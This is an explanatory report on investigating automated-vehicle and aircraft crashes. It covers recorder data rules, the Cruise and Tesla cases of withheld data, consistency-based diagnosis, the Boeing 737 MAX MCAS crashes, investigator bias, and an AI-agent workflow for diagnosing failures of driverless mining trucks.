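Investigators also need the maker to explain what the values mean. For a full second in the Philadelphia data, the BlueCruise module records "no vehicle" ahead but lists the type of vehicle as "moving." "Moving" is the default value, which the module records when it has detected nothing within 150 meters. Without knowing this, a reader might think that the car was still tracking the Genesis.

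This kind of gap makes automation seem less involved in crashes than it is. A police officer who finds an impaired driver, a high speed and no braking has a seemingly complete explanation and little reason to ask a carmaker to decrypt a module, so the crash is recorded as human error. Automation is more likely to come up when a driver mentions it or a federal investigator gets involved, but the NTSB investigates very few road crashes.

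Ford staff learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked for details. Ford's telematics programs do not transmit whether an air bag has deployed. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford contained nothing about BlueCruise.

Some crashes never reach the federal file because the company doesn't hear of them, and the number that do depends partly on each maker's telematics. Investigators can also learn the circumstances of a crash late. After a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the NTSB became aware of the circumstances only when NHTSA opened a defect investigation more than seven weeks later, according to the board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

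### What recorder rules require

The US rule on event data recorders applies to cars that have one, as nearly all new cars do. The amended rule lengthens the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and requires more frequent sampling, which together raise the minimum number of readings of each value from about 10 to about 200. NHTSA made the change after its research found that 5-second recordings often missed important maneuvers in crashes at intersections or where a car left the road.

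The amendment adds no data about automation, so it would have helped little with the Ford crashes. NHTSA had planned to propose adding such data to the rule but dropped the plan in 2025.

The NTSB had asked for such data since the Williston crash. In 2017 it made three recommendations:

- that the US Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash;
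- that NHTSA use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and make the data readily available, at least to federal investigators;
- that NHTSA set a standard reporting format and require makers to report crashes and the miles driven with automation on.

In 2020 the NTSB classified the response to all three recommendations as unacceptable. The Standing General Order of 2021 met part of the third by requiring crash reports. In March 2026 the NTSB closed all three recommendations, classified the response as unacceptable, and replaced them.

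The board now recommends that NHTSA require cars with partial driving automation to notify their makers of reportable crashes and to record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it engaged or refused to, what alerts the driver received, and any system faults. Those records would have shown whether BlueCruise was on. But the minimum list omits the objects the system detected, which were the largest gap in the San Antonio records. The board also dropped its 2017 request that investigators have ready access to the data, although it names poor access as a problem elsewhere in the report.

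Europe requires cars to record more. According to the NTSB, the European Union has required new car models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, to record the state of all their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule covers parts of partial driving automation, such as automatic lane steering, without naming it. The technical regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves tools and methods for retrieving the data to national or regional rules, so the EU has done more to get data recorded than to make sure investigators can read it.

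The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 address both problems, but only for automated driving systems, so they would not cover the Fords, which needed a driver to watch the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the rules require a data storage system (DSSAD) that records time-stamped events, such as the automation switching on or off or the car leaving the conditions it was built for. A collision also triggers a continuous recording of the car's motion and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment proposed during drafting would make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

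GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a requirement that the data be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The draft reviewed in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also required standard formats and an explanation from the manufacturer of what the data mean, so an investigator would not have to guess that "moving" was a default. Although the standard is public, nothing in these provisions requires anyone to publish the data.

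The rules are not yet in force everywhere, and they exist in two versions under two treaties. One version governs vehicle approvals in Europe and elsewhere. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on July 30 and gave them six months to object. It fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The United States belongs to the other treaty. Sidley explains that a regulation adopted under that treaty does not change US law unless the US government chooses to write it into its own rules.

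### Data that companies hold back

Withholding differs from the other gaps because whoever withholds a record may already know what it shows, and may be withholding it for that reason.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by the company Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its public statements and its first crash report to NHTSA. California's DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24.

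Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that employees who knew of the dragging did not mention it. A technical review by the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of staying where it was. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

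The first accounts of the crash were correct but incomplete. They described a human driver causing the collision and the robotaxi braking, but left out the dragging of the pedestrian, which the automated system caused. An outsider might have learned of the dragging from a witness or another video, but only Cruise's data could have shown that the system mistook the collision for a side impact.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to tell withheld data from lost data. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial driving automation, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. Tesla told her family's lawyers that it did not have key data from the crash. The family's expert later recovered the data from the car's computer, along with evidence that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes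 of the crash. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs about $243 million.

Until the expert examined the computer, anyone relying on the public record would have had to treat the data as lost in the crash. When only the maker has looked for a file, its statement that the file can't be found is an unverified claim.

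Tesla's robotaxi reports are a less damaging case. For most of a year, Tesla had NHTSA redact the narrative from every crash report on its automated driving system. In May 2026, Tesla refiled the reports with the narratives visible. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces all 17 narratives, which cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026.

In seven of them, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In five, the system hit something stationary: a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. In two, a remote human operator took over and drove into an obstacle. The other three involved a dog, a car reversing the wrong way and a punctured tire.

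The redactions hid a good deal that favored Tesla's software. In one July 2025 crash, the car hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Anyone who saw only the unredacted fields of the report would probably have blamed the automated system, but according to the narrative, the car was standing still until the remote operator drove it over the curb. The narrative also revealed a problem with remote driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that other robotaxi services do not usually allow remote driving.

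Withholding only some crash reports can bias the public record in a way that withholding all of them doesn't. Suppose a company has 100 crashes and its software is at fault in 50. If it withholds 40 of those 50 reports but only 20 of the other 50, the public sees 40 reports, and the software is at fault in 10 of them. The apparent share is 25%, half the true one. Withholding all 100 reports would leave the public uninformed but wouldn't skew the sample. Tesla's blanket redaction was closer to withholding everything, while Cruise left out the worst part of a single event.

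Tesla argued that publishing its crash narratives would harm it financially because competitors could use them to judge its progress. That is plausible, since five collisions with stationary objects do suggest a weakness at close range. But Electrek reports that every other operator of automated driving systems published its narratives, and those companies compete in the same market. The argument seems stronger for withholding software versions than for withholding a plain account of which vehicle hit which.

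Privacy is another reason records are limited. The Ford driver-monitoring module saved a photograph of each driver, and a log of trips shows where somebody has been. The UN provisions restrict access to some time stamps on data protection grounds. Collecting data also costs money. The European suppliers' association CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that excessive retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

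Companies other than carmakers also withhold data. The San Antonio driver had a second phone with an internet-based number that belonged to Google. The NTSB sent several subpoena requests for its records but had received nothing by the time it published its report, so it could not check whether he had used that phone before the crash.

Recording and disclosing data voluntarily can also count against a company. No US rule required Ford to record what BlueCruise or its driver monitoring was doing, and the data Ford chose to keep became the main evidence for the NTSB's criticism of that monitoring. A maker that recorded less would have given investigators less evidence to use against it. Requiring every maker to record the same data would remove the advantage of recording less.

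## Finding the fault inside a system from records of its behaviour

Even an accurate record can fit more than one fault. For example, the data saved after the San Antonio crash are consistent with the Ford never detecting the stopped Honda, but also with the Ford detecting it and not reacting. In such cases the third premise, that only one fault fits the record, is false.

A diagnosis is an explanation of a failure that is consistent with both the record and a description of how the system works. Two faults are indistinguishable if either would have produced the values in the record. Faults that are indistinguishable in one record may be easy to tell apart if the system logs more.

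### A worked example

Suppose an operator tells a drone to climb to 50 meters and hover. The drone's program follows a simple rule: climb at 2 meters a second while the height sensor reads less than 50 meters, then hold. A radar on the ground tracks the drone as it passes 50 meters and keeps climbing. The track ends 4 seconds later, with the drone at 58 meters. Three possible faults are:

| Fault | Height on radar (m) | Sensor reading (m) |
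|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 10 meters too low | 50 rising to 58 | 40 rising to 48 |
| Sensor is stuck at 40 meters | 50 rising to 58 | 40 throughout |
| Program keeps climbing past its target | 50 rising to 58 | 50 rising to 58 |

All three faults would produce the same track, so they can't be told apart by analysing the track. If the drone logged its sensor readings, those would be enough to identify the fault, because each fault would produce different readings.

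A longer track would have helped only to distinguish the sensor fault from the other two. A drone whose sensor reads 10 meters too low levels off at 60 meters, one second after this track ends, while a drone with either of the other faults keeps climbing. The sensor readings could also be insufficient if there were another possible fault. For example, if the motors had jammed at climbing power, the readings would have risen from 50 to 58 meters, just as they would with the program fault, so the analyst would also need the commands that the program sent to the motors.

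### Consistency-based diagnosis

Engineers call this method consistency-based diagnosis. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave it a general form. It starts with a description of the system (SD), which states how each part behaves when it works, and an observation (OBS). If the observation contradicts the assumption that every part is working, something is faulty. A diagnosis is then a minimal set of parts, Δ, for which these statements are consistent:

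SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

AB(c) means that part c is abnormal. The analyst assumes that the parts in Δ are faulty and all the others work, then checks whether the observation is possible under that assumption. "Minimal" means that no smaller subset of Δ also passes this check. Without that condition, calling every part faulty would count as a diagnosis of almost any failure.

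Reiter proved that a new measurement leaves the list of diagnoses unchanged if none of them predicted a different result, so even accurate new data can be useless. A measurement can also make the explanation more complicated. In one of Reiter's examples, a circuit of three multipliers and two adders gives a wrong answer. There are four possible diagnoses, two with a single faulty part and two with a pair. The single-fault diagnoses predict that a certain multiplier's output is 6, and the others predict 4. If the output is 5, all four diagnoses fail, and every new one needs three faulty parts.

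Analysts usually prefer a single fault because parts normally fail independently, so two rarely fail at once. They can still err by overlooking a candidate diagnosis. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that even Reiter's own procedure for listing diagnoses could miss some. Hamscher and Davis (1987) identified a harder problem in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*. Diagnostic programs cannot find kinds of fault that are not among their hypotheses. Outsiders face both problems and often lack a good description of the system as well.

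### The automatic trim function of the 737 MAX

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 show how much an onboard recorder can add to a record made from outside the aircraft. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

Both planes had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle tips the plane's nose up or down. Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to improve the plane's behavior near a stall, when the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Sensors on the left and right of the plane measure this angle, called the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them.

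When the flaps were in, the autopilot was off and the sensor's reading was too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again 5 seconds after they let go. To keep it from restarting, they had to disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* quotes a November 2018 bulletin in which Boeing described this pattern to airlines. So when the Ethiopian plane crashed, investigators already had a description to compare with its data.

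### What the satellite tracks supported

The first data on the Ethiopian flight came from ADS-B broadcasts. The public had only an incomplete recording from commercial tracking services, according to Satcom Guru (2019). Aireon, which picks up these broadcasts by satellite, shared its data with several parties but not with the public.

Canada used the satellite data when it grounded the 737 MAX on March 13. Associated Press (2019) reported that transport minister Marc Garneau said a comparison of vertical fluctuations had found a "similar profile" to the Lion Air flight. He stressed that the evidence was not conclusive, according to Fortune (2019). Experts could still reasonably disagree, and former Boeing engineer Peter Lemme judged the crashes to be unrelated in Scientific American's *Despite Similarities, Are the Two Recent 737 Max 8 Crashes a Coincidence?* (2019).

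The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received Aireon's data on March 11, according to PaxEx.Aero (2019). On March 12 the agency said it had found "no basis" for a grounding, and on March 13 it grounded the planes. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019) quotes the agency's acting head as saying enhanced satellite data showed the two tracks were "very close."

The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites the tracks as well as new information from the wreckage about the plane's configuration just after takeoff. Even with both kinds of evidence, the FAA said only that the similarities warranted further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause."

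The tracks could not have supported a stronger conclusion because they did not include the readings of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors or the commands to its stabilizer. A bad sensor feeding MCAS could make a plane repeatedly climb and dip, but so could a faulty trim motor, a problem with the elevators or pilots reacting to false airspeeds. Comparing the two flights made a shared cause more likely but did not show which of these it was.

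A regulator can ground a plane before anyone has diagnosed the fault. Two crashes of a new model within five months, both soon after takeoff and with similar vertical profiles, were enough to justify stopping flights until investigators could read the flight recorders.

### What the flight recorders added

By March 18, French investigators had confirmed strong similarities between the two planes' recorder data, according to AirlineGeeks' *French Aviation Safety Agency Confirms Similarities in 737 MAX Accidents* (2019). *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page from France's air accident investigation agency (BEA), gives the full sequence of events on the Ethiopian flight by reproducing Ethiopia's summary.

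Both angle-of-attack readings were normal during the takeoff roll. Soon after liftoff, the left reading rose to 74.5 degrees in three quarters of a second, while the right one peaked at 15.3. The left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on almost to the end. The left and right airspeed and altitude readings also began to differ. A single bad sensor explains all these symptoms, without several instruments having failed at once.

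The recorder stored the trim commands and the stabilizer's position as separate signals. The automatic nose-down commands began once the flaps were fully retracted. The first lasted 9 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units, a change of 2.5 units, or 2.5 degrees. According to the Ethiopian report, as quoted by AirInsight, that is the most MCAS could command in one increment. Each of the three later commands came about 5 seconds after the pilots stopped trimming, which is the delay Boeing had described. A faulty trim motor would be very unlikely to match both the size and the timing.

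During one of the later MCAS commands, the stabilizer did not move. Either the pilots had used the cutout switches or the motor had failed. According to SKYbrary, both pilots had noted the cutout, and the stabilizer moved again under electric trim later in the flight, which rules out motor failure. If the recorder had stored only the stabilizer's position, an analyst would not have known that MCAS was still sending commands.

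The recorder did not store two warnings meant to alert the pilots that the left and right airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. Investigators calculated that both had appeared and confirmed this in Boeing's engineering simulator. Because the pilots never mentioned the warnings, the BEA concluded that they most probably did not see them.

### The dispute over what broke the sensor

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) published its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), almost four years after the crash. It names one probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of a wrong angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB and the BEA, which both took part in the investigation, agree about the role of MCAS but dispute what the report says about the sensor and the pilots.

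According to NTSB (2023), the Ethiopian report concludes that electrical anomalies present since the plane's production made the sensor's heater fail, which led to the bad readings. The NTSB and the BEA concluded instead that an object, most likely a bird, hit the sensor's vane and broke it off. In the BEA's account, the impact also broke the wires to the heater.

Evidence that the heater had lost power would fit both explanations, because its failure causes the bad readings in one and results from the impact in the other. The sudden change after takeoff also fits both, since a broken vane and an electrical fault can each change a reading abruptly. A broken vane or bird remains near the runway would have been good evidence of an impact, but a flight recorder can't capture either.

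The evidence for a bird strike came from outside the recorder. The sensor's manufacturer concluded from wind tunnel tests, modeling and an analysis of how the vane could break that an impact was the only possible explanation. The manufacturer had an interest in finding that its product did not fail on its own, but two national agencies accepted the result, and the NTSB says the Ethiopian report left out the evidence the NTSB had supplied. The impact explanation seems better supported.

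Mechanics had replaced the Lion Air plane's original sensor with a refurbished one, according to a document on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website. Because the two planes' sensors had different histories, investigators had to diagnose each one separately, even after they had used the recorders to confirm the part MCAS played in both crashes.

### The dispute over the pilots

All three agencies had the same record of what the pilots did. When the stick shaker came on, the procedure was to switch off the autopilot and the automatic throttle. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot, and it stayed on for 33 seconds after the third attempt. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust. After the first MCAS command, the captain trimmed the nose back up for only 2 seconds. A later input of 9 seconds canceled the second command but not the first.

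The BEA considers these actions, and poor coordination between the pilots, part of the chain of events that led to the crash. The NTSB went further and listed the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust as a cause. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The Ethiopian report calls the MCAS activation "unrecoverable," and its ten contributing factors all concern MCAS, Boeing's design process or the information Boeing gave pilots. One is that Boeing had not evaluated how the combined alarms would affect pilots' ability to recognize the problem.

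In Reiter's terms, the agencies have the same observation but different descriptions of the system. If a working crew is defined as one that follows the checklists, the recorded actions are a fault. If it is defined as one that does what ordinary pilots do amid several false alarms, the same actions may be normal, and the fault is in a design that relied on pilots doing better. More recorder data would not show which description to use.

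The two views lead to different lessons, and there is a good case for keeping both. The BEA argues that studying the crew's performance would produce safety lessons beyond those about MCAS. But the NTSB's claim that the crew could have recovered is a counterfactual, which the recorded actions alone can't establish.

Outsiders are in a poor position to judge. According to the BEA, the Ethiopian bureau removed the parts of the cockpit transcript that reveal the first officer's difficulties. The Ethiopian bureau's report also links to a different version of the BEA's comments from the one the BEA asked it to attach, so readers need to get the final comments from the BEA.

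### MayDay: logging what the program did

Investigators could diagnose the MAX crashes without the source code of MCAS because MCAS responded to a bad reading as its designers had intended. A bug in the program is harder to find, as with the delivery drone's missing check. Kim and colleagues built a tool called MayDay to find such bugs in drones that run ArduPilot. MayDay records which parts of the program ran, in addition to the ordinary log of each controller's state, such as the drone's target and actual speeds.

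It works in five steps:

1. Before the flight, MayDay maps how the control variables depend on each other. For example, the target acceleration depends on the target speed. It finds the code behind each link and adds logging there, which covers about 40% of the program's basic blocks (short runs of instructions that always execute together).
2. During the flight, the program stamps both logs with the number of the current control step, so nobody has to align two clocks later.
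3. After a crash, MayDay searches the controller log backward to find which controller went wrong first.
4. It works out which variable went bad. If the measured speed disagrees with the speed calculated from the acceleration, for instance, the likely problem is in how the program processed its sensor data. If they agree, the controller's settings or calculations are more likely.
5. It traces that variable back through the execution log and lists the blocks that could have corrupted it. A person then reads those blocks to find the bug.

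In one test case, an operator slowed a drone to 15 centimeters a second to film a site, and the drone then did not respond to any command to speed up. An observer could not tell whether the cause was a lost radio link, a weak motor or a software fault. The controller log rules out a weak motor, because the drone's actual speed matched its target speed. The problem was that the target speed no longer changed in response to the operator's commands.

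MayDay narrowed the search to 12 blocks, where the researchers found the mistake. The program was supposed to reject any requested speed below 20 centimeters a second, but it checked the drone's current speed instead. It therefore accepted the slow setting and then rejected every later change.

Kim and colleagues tested MayDay on ten accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs. MayDay left 7 to 50 blocks to read (22 to 137 lines of code), which always included the bug. A simpler method that used the source code and the controller log left 4,084 to 5,425 blocks. Not all of that improvement comes from the extra logging, because the simpler method also lacked MayDay's map of the control variables.

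The extra logging is practical on a small drone. In flights with a real quadrotor, it used an average of 3.3% of the time available for each task, and the program still met its deadlines. The logs came to at most 1.3 gigabytes in 30 minutes. The execution log grew about 47 times as fast as the ordinary one, so the overhead would matter more in a system that already logs a lot.

The test was favorable to MayDay in some ways. For safety, the researchers ran the accidents in a simulator, using the real autopilot program with a simulated drone. They also chose accidents they knew were caused by the kind of bug MayDay looks for. The tool does not handle broken parts, false GPS signals or general software errors such as memory corruption, so an investigator with a real wreck would have to rule those out by other means.

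MayDay also works only if someone adds the logging before the crash, so investigators can't use it on existing collections such as the shared PX4 logs.

### When one more signal is worth more than more analysis

A record of how a system moved can rule out faults that would have made it move differently. If a plane gains speed in level flight, for example, its engines have not all failed. Such a record is much less useful for telling apart faults that act through the same part. A bad angle sensor, a software error and a faulty trim motor all affect a plane's path by moving its stabilizer, so they can leave very similar tracks. Likewise, video of the robotaxi passing a school bus in Austin could not show that a remote assistant had given the car a wrong answer.

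An investigator can decide whether to keep analyzing by listing the remaining candidate faults and the values each would produce in every recorded signal. If two candidates would produce different values, more analysis may distinguish between them. For example, the Ethiopian plane's data already contained the 5-second gaps between trim commands, and comparing those gaps with Boeing's bulletin made a motor fault very unlikely.

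If all the candidate faults would produce the same recorded values, more analysis of those values can't show which fault occurred. It can at most suggest which kind of fault is more common. Another signal would help more, provided that the candidate faults would produce different values for it. For the 737 MAX, the two angle-of-attack readings did more to locate the fault than any comparison of flight paths could.

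A signal with two possible values can divide the candidate faults into at most two groups, and n such signals can divide them into at most 2<sup>n</sup>, so separating eight candidates takes at least three such signals. The most useful signal to request first is usually one that splits the list roughly in half. If nobody recorded that signal or its owner won't release it, the analyst should report all the remaining candidates instead of picking the most plausible.

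## How investigators' expectations affect their conclusions

The agencies that disagreed about the Ethiopian pilots had the same recorder data. Investigators can interpret the same record differently because they already know how events ended, have heard a theory about the cause, or have their own idea of how far back to look for causes. Rechecking the data won't reveal these influences, since the data may be accurate.

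Suppose a driverless shuttle traveling at 8 meters a second hits a parked trailer. Its log shows that the camera lost sight of the trailer in low sun and that the brakes came on half a second before impact. The log also shows 30 similar camera lapses earlier that day, all harmless. A technician wrote that morning that the brakes felt weak, and the company stated in a filing that the shuttle's radar was removed a year earlier to cut costs.

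Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. For example, an investigator who knows that a shuttle crashed may call the last camera loss before the crash a clear warning and blame the remote staff for not stopping the shuttle. But to the staff, that loss looked like the 30 harmless ones before it.

Another investigator reads the technician's note first and takes the collision as proof of weak brakes. But the shuttle was at most 4 meters from the trailer when the brakes came on. Even with good brakes, decelerating at 5 meters per second squared, it would have needed 6.4 meters to stop, so it would have hit the trailer anyway. The investigator's mistake, giving too much weight to the first theory, is called anchoring.

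The finding also depends on when the investigator stops asking "why". The shuttle braked late because the sun blinded its camera and it had no radar. The company had removed the radar to save money. An investigator who stops at the sun recommends a lens hood, one who stops at the missing radar recommends a second sensor, and one who stops at the cost cut recommends a review of how the company approves such cuts.

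### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) measured how learning an outcome changes people's judgments. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but this sentence was false for three of the groups.

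Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Telling students that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The estimate for the reported outcome rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of one fact, that the British officers became cautious only after sharp defeats, at 5.8 out of 7 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. An accident investigator makes the same kind of judgment when choosing which log entries to put in a timeline.

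In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction made little difference.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. The effect may therefore be smaller or less reliable than originally reported.

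Fischhoff acknowledges that learning from an outcome can be reasonable. For example, a crash is good evidence that a system can crash. But it is a mistake to assume that the people involved could have seen the crash coming. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) calls an investigator who makes this mistake a "retrospective outsider", who points out where people went wrong without explaining why they acted as they did.

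The severity of an outcome can also affect who gets blamed. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation into each, and varied only what happened to the patient. Forty participants recommended punishing staff when the patient came to little or no harm, compared with 62 when the patient died. Ratings of staff responsibility rose only slightly, from 2.99 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. Patient safety experts showed the same pattern more weakly. The most detailed public records tend to cover fatal accidents, so their readers may be especially prone to this bias.

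Although investigators can't forget that a crash happened, they can check whether the supposed warning signs also appeared on uneventful trips. The shuttle's 30 harmless camera losses are this kind of evidence. Public records seldom include it, because most are created in response to a failure.

### Anchoring on a first theory

In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) tested anchoring with a fictional workplace accident. Participants first saw a safety report that described either a worker or a tire as having an unsafe history. They then read the accident file, which MacLean wrote to implicate both equally. Students warned about the worker assigned 58% of the cause to the worker and 32% to the tire. Those warned about the tire assigned 43% to the worker and 48% to the tire.

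An unsafe history can be a fair reason to suspect someone, so the shift alone doesn't prove that the students reasoned badly. MacLean then gave them two new pieces of evidence, one against the worker and one against the tire. On average, the students thought both supported their original view. This could be a sign of bias, but students who had blamed both the worker and the tire could reasonably see support in each.

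Experience does not seem to prevent the problem. The 39 professional investigators in MacLean's study also blamed the worker more than the tire after reading that the worker was unsafe. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, found that professionals were more inclined than students to blame a person instead of the situation, while believing that they were objective. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

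Warning people about bias can help, but they may correct for it badly. Training about tunnel vision led MacLean's students who had read about an unsafe worker to divide the blame more evenly, but those who had read about an unsafe tire overcorrected and blamed the worker too much. Withholding a theory from investigators may be safer than telling them to resist it.

Language models can anchor too. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran six open models 48,000 times on faults in cloud software and used another model to label reasoning errors in a sample of the results. Diagnoses that showed anchoring were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be correct. Hard cases might cause both anchoring and wrong answers, and the models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

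### Where to stop asking why

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigation has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes an investigation identifies depend on a "pragmatic stop-rule", a practical decision about when to end the analysis. According to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, deadlines and resources often limit how deep an investigation goes, and investigators often look for someone to hold liable.

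Pony.ai's recall shows how the point where an investigation stops affects what people learn from it. The diagnosis ended at a rounding error, which the company could fix in its code. Someone who kept going might ask why a self-check could shut down the driving system of a moving car, or why testing had missed the problem. These questions don't make the diagnosis wrong, but they could lead to changes that prevent other failures. Investigators should explain why they stopped where they did, especially if the last cause they name is also the easiest to fix.

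### Diagnosing driverless trucks from one recording

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues built AI agents to diagnose failures of Volvo's driverless mining trucks and tried to limit anchoring. The agents work from a short ticket written by the person who reported the problem, one recording of the truck's run, and the source code. They do not re-run the driving software or simulate the incident.

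First, a language model rewrites the ticket in neutral terms, keeping what the reporter observed and moving any suspected cause to a separate file. Because the time on a ticket can be several minutes late, the system then searches the log for the last normal moment and the first error. Scripts pick out unusual signals and events around those times, and a model condenses them into an event chain, a timeline that all the analysts share. In an earlier version, each analyst searched the recording separately, which made the median cost per incident more than twice as high.

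The analysts are separate sessions of the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and can't see each other's work. Each has a different method:

- The structured analyst builds a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the symptom and branches into the conditions that could produce it.
- The creative analyst keeps asking "why" and compares where and when the problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but didn't.
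- The code analyst traces messages and function calls through the source code.
- The regression analyst looks for a recent code change that could have introduced the fault.
- The seed evaluator looks for evidence for and against the reporter's theory, which no other analyst sees. It runs only if the ticket contains a theory.

The analysts can also search the logs and code for more detail. They must list evidence against each of their hypotheses or state that they found none. The system then merges hypotheses that describe the same fault, and another session of the model rates them. The final ranking also favors hypotheses that several analysts reached separately.

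### Results on 12 incidents

Seegers and colleagues tested the workflow on 12 past incidents whose fixes were already known, using the code as it stood just before each fix. They compared the workflow with a single agent that had the same model, tools and code, but saw the original ticket. In the table, a fault counts as found if any of the top three hypotheses included the right location.

| | Workflow | Single agent |
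|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Found the faulty file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found the faulty function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The workflow did better, but 12 incidents are too few to rule out luck. At the file level, the two systems' results differed in only four incidents. The workflow did better in three and the single agent in one. Four coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 63% of the time.

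The workflow also cost about nine times as much. Seegers and colleagues did not test whether repeated runs of the single agent, for the same money, would have done as well. So even if the workflow had clearly done better, that would not have shown that hiding the reporter's theory was the reason.

An explanation can be wrong even when it names the right file. Two engineers from the truck software team compared the workflow's top three hypotheses with the actual fix. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 incidents and the other in 4. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other rejected, so they seem to have differed mainly in how complete an explanation had to be. In 3 incidents, the workflow named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation.

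The engineers were more positive about the event chains. Each thought the chain at least narrowed the search to the right area in 9 of the 12 incidents. But they already knew the fix when they rated the chains, and Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may have affected the ratings. The engineers did not rate the single agent's explanations, so the comparison between the two systems uses only code locations.

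### When the reporter's theory misled and when it helped

In one incident, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, beside a forbidden drop-off. In some repeated runs, it drove onto the edge. The reporter saw that the truck had briefly exceeded the speed limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a gap between the "on" and "off" thresholds that keeps a system from rapidly switching on and off.

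Hysteresis was missing, but from a different part of the software. The truck searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed. When it briefly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the edge.

All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter in treating the incident as a speed or braking problem. In the workflow, the neutral ticket recorded that the truck had gone too fast but left out the reporter's explanation. The structured analyst traced the speeding to the terrain search, and both engineers accepted its answer. However, that hypothesis ranked only third, partly because no other analyst had found it.

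In another incident, the reporter's theory was needed to find the right explanation. Only the seed evaluator found that explanation, which both engineers gave the top score. The single agent, which also saw the theory, found the right file.

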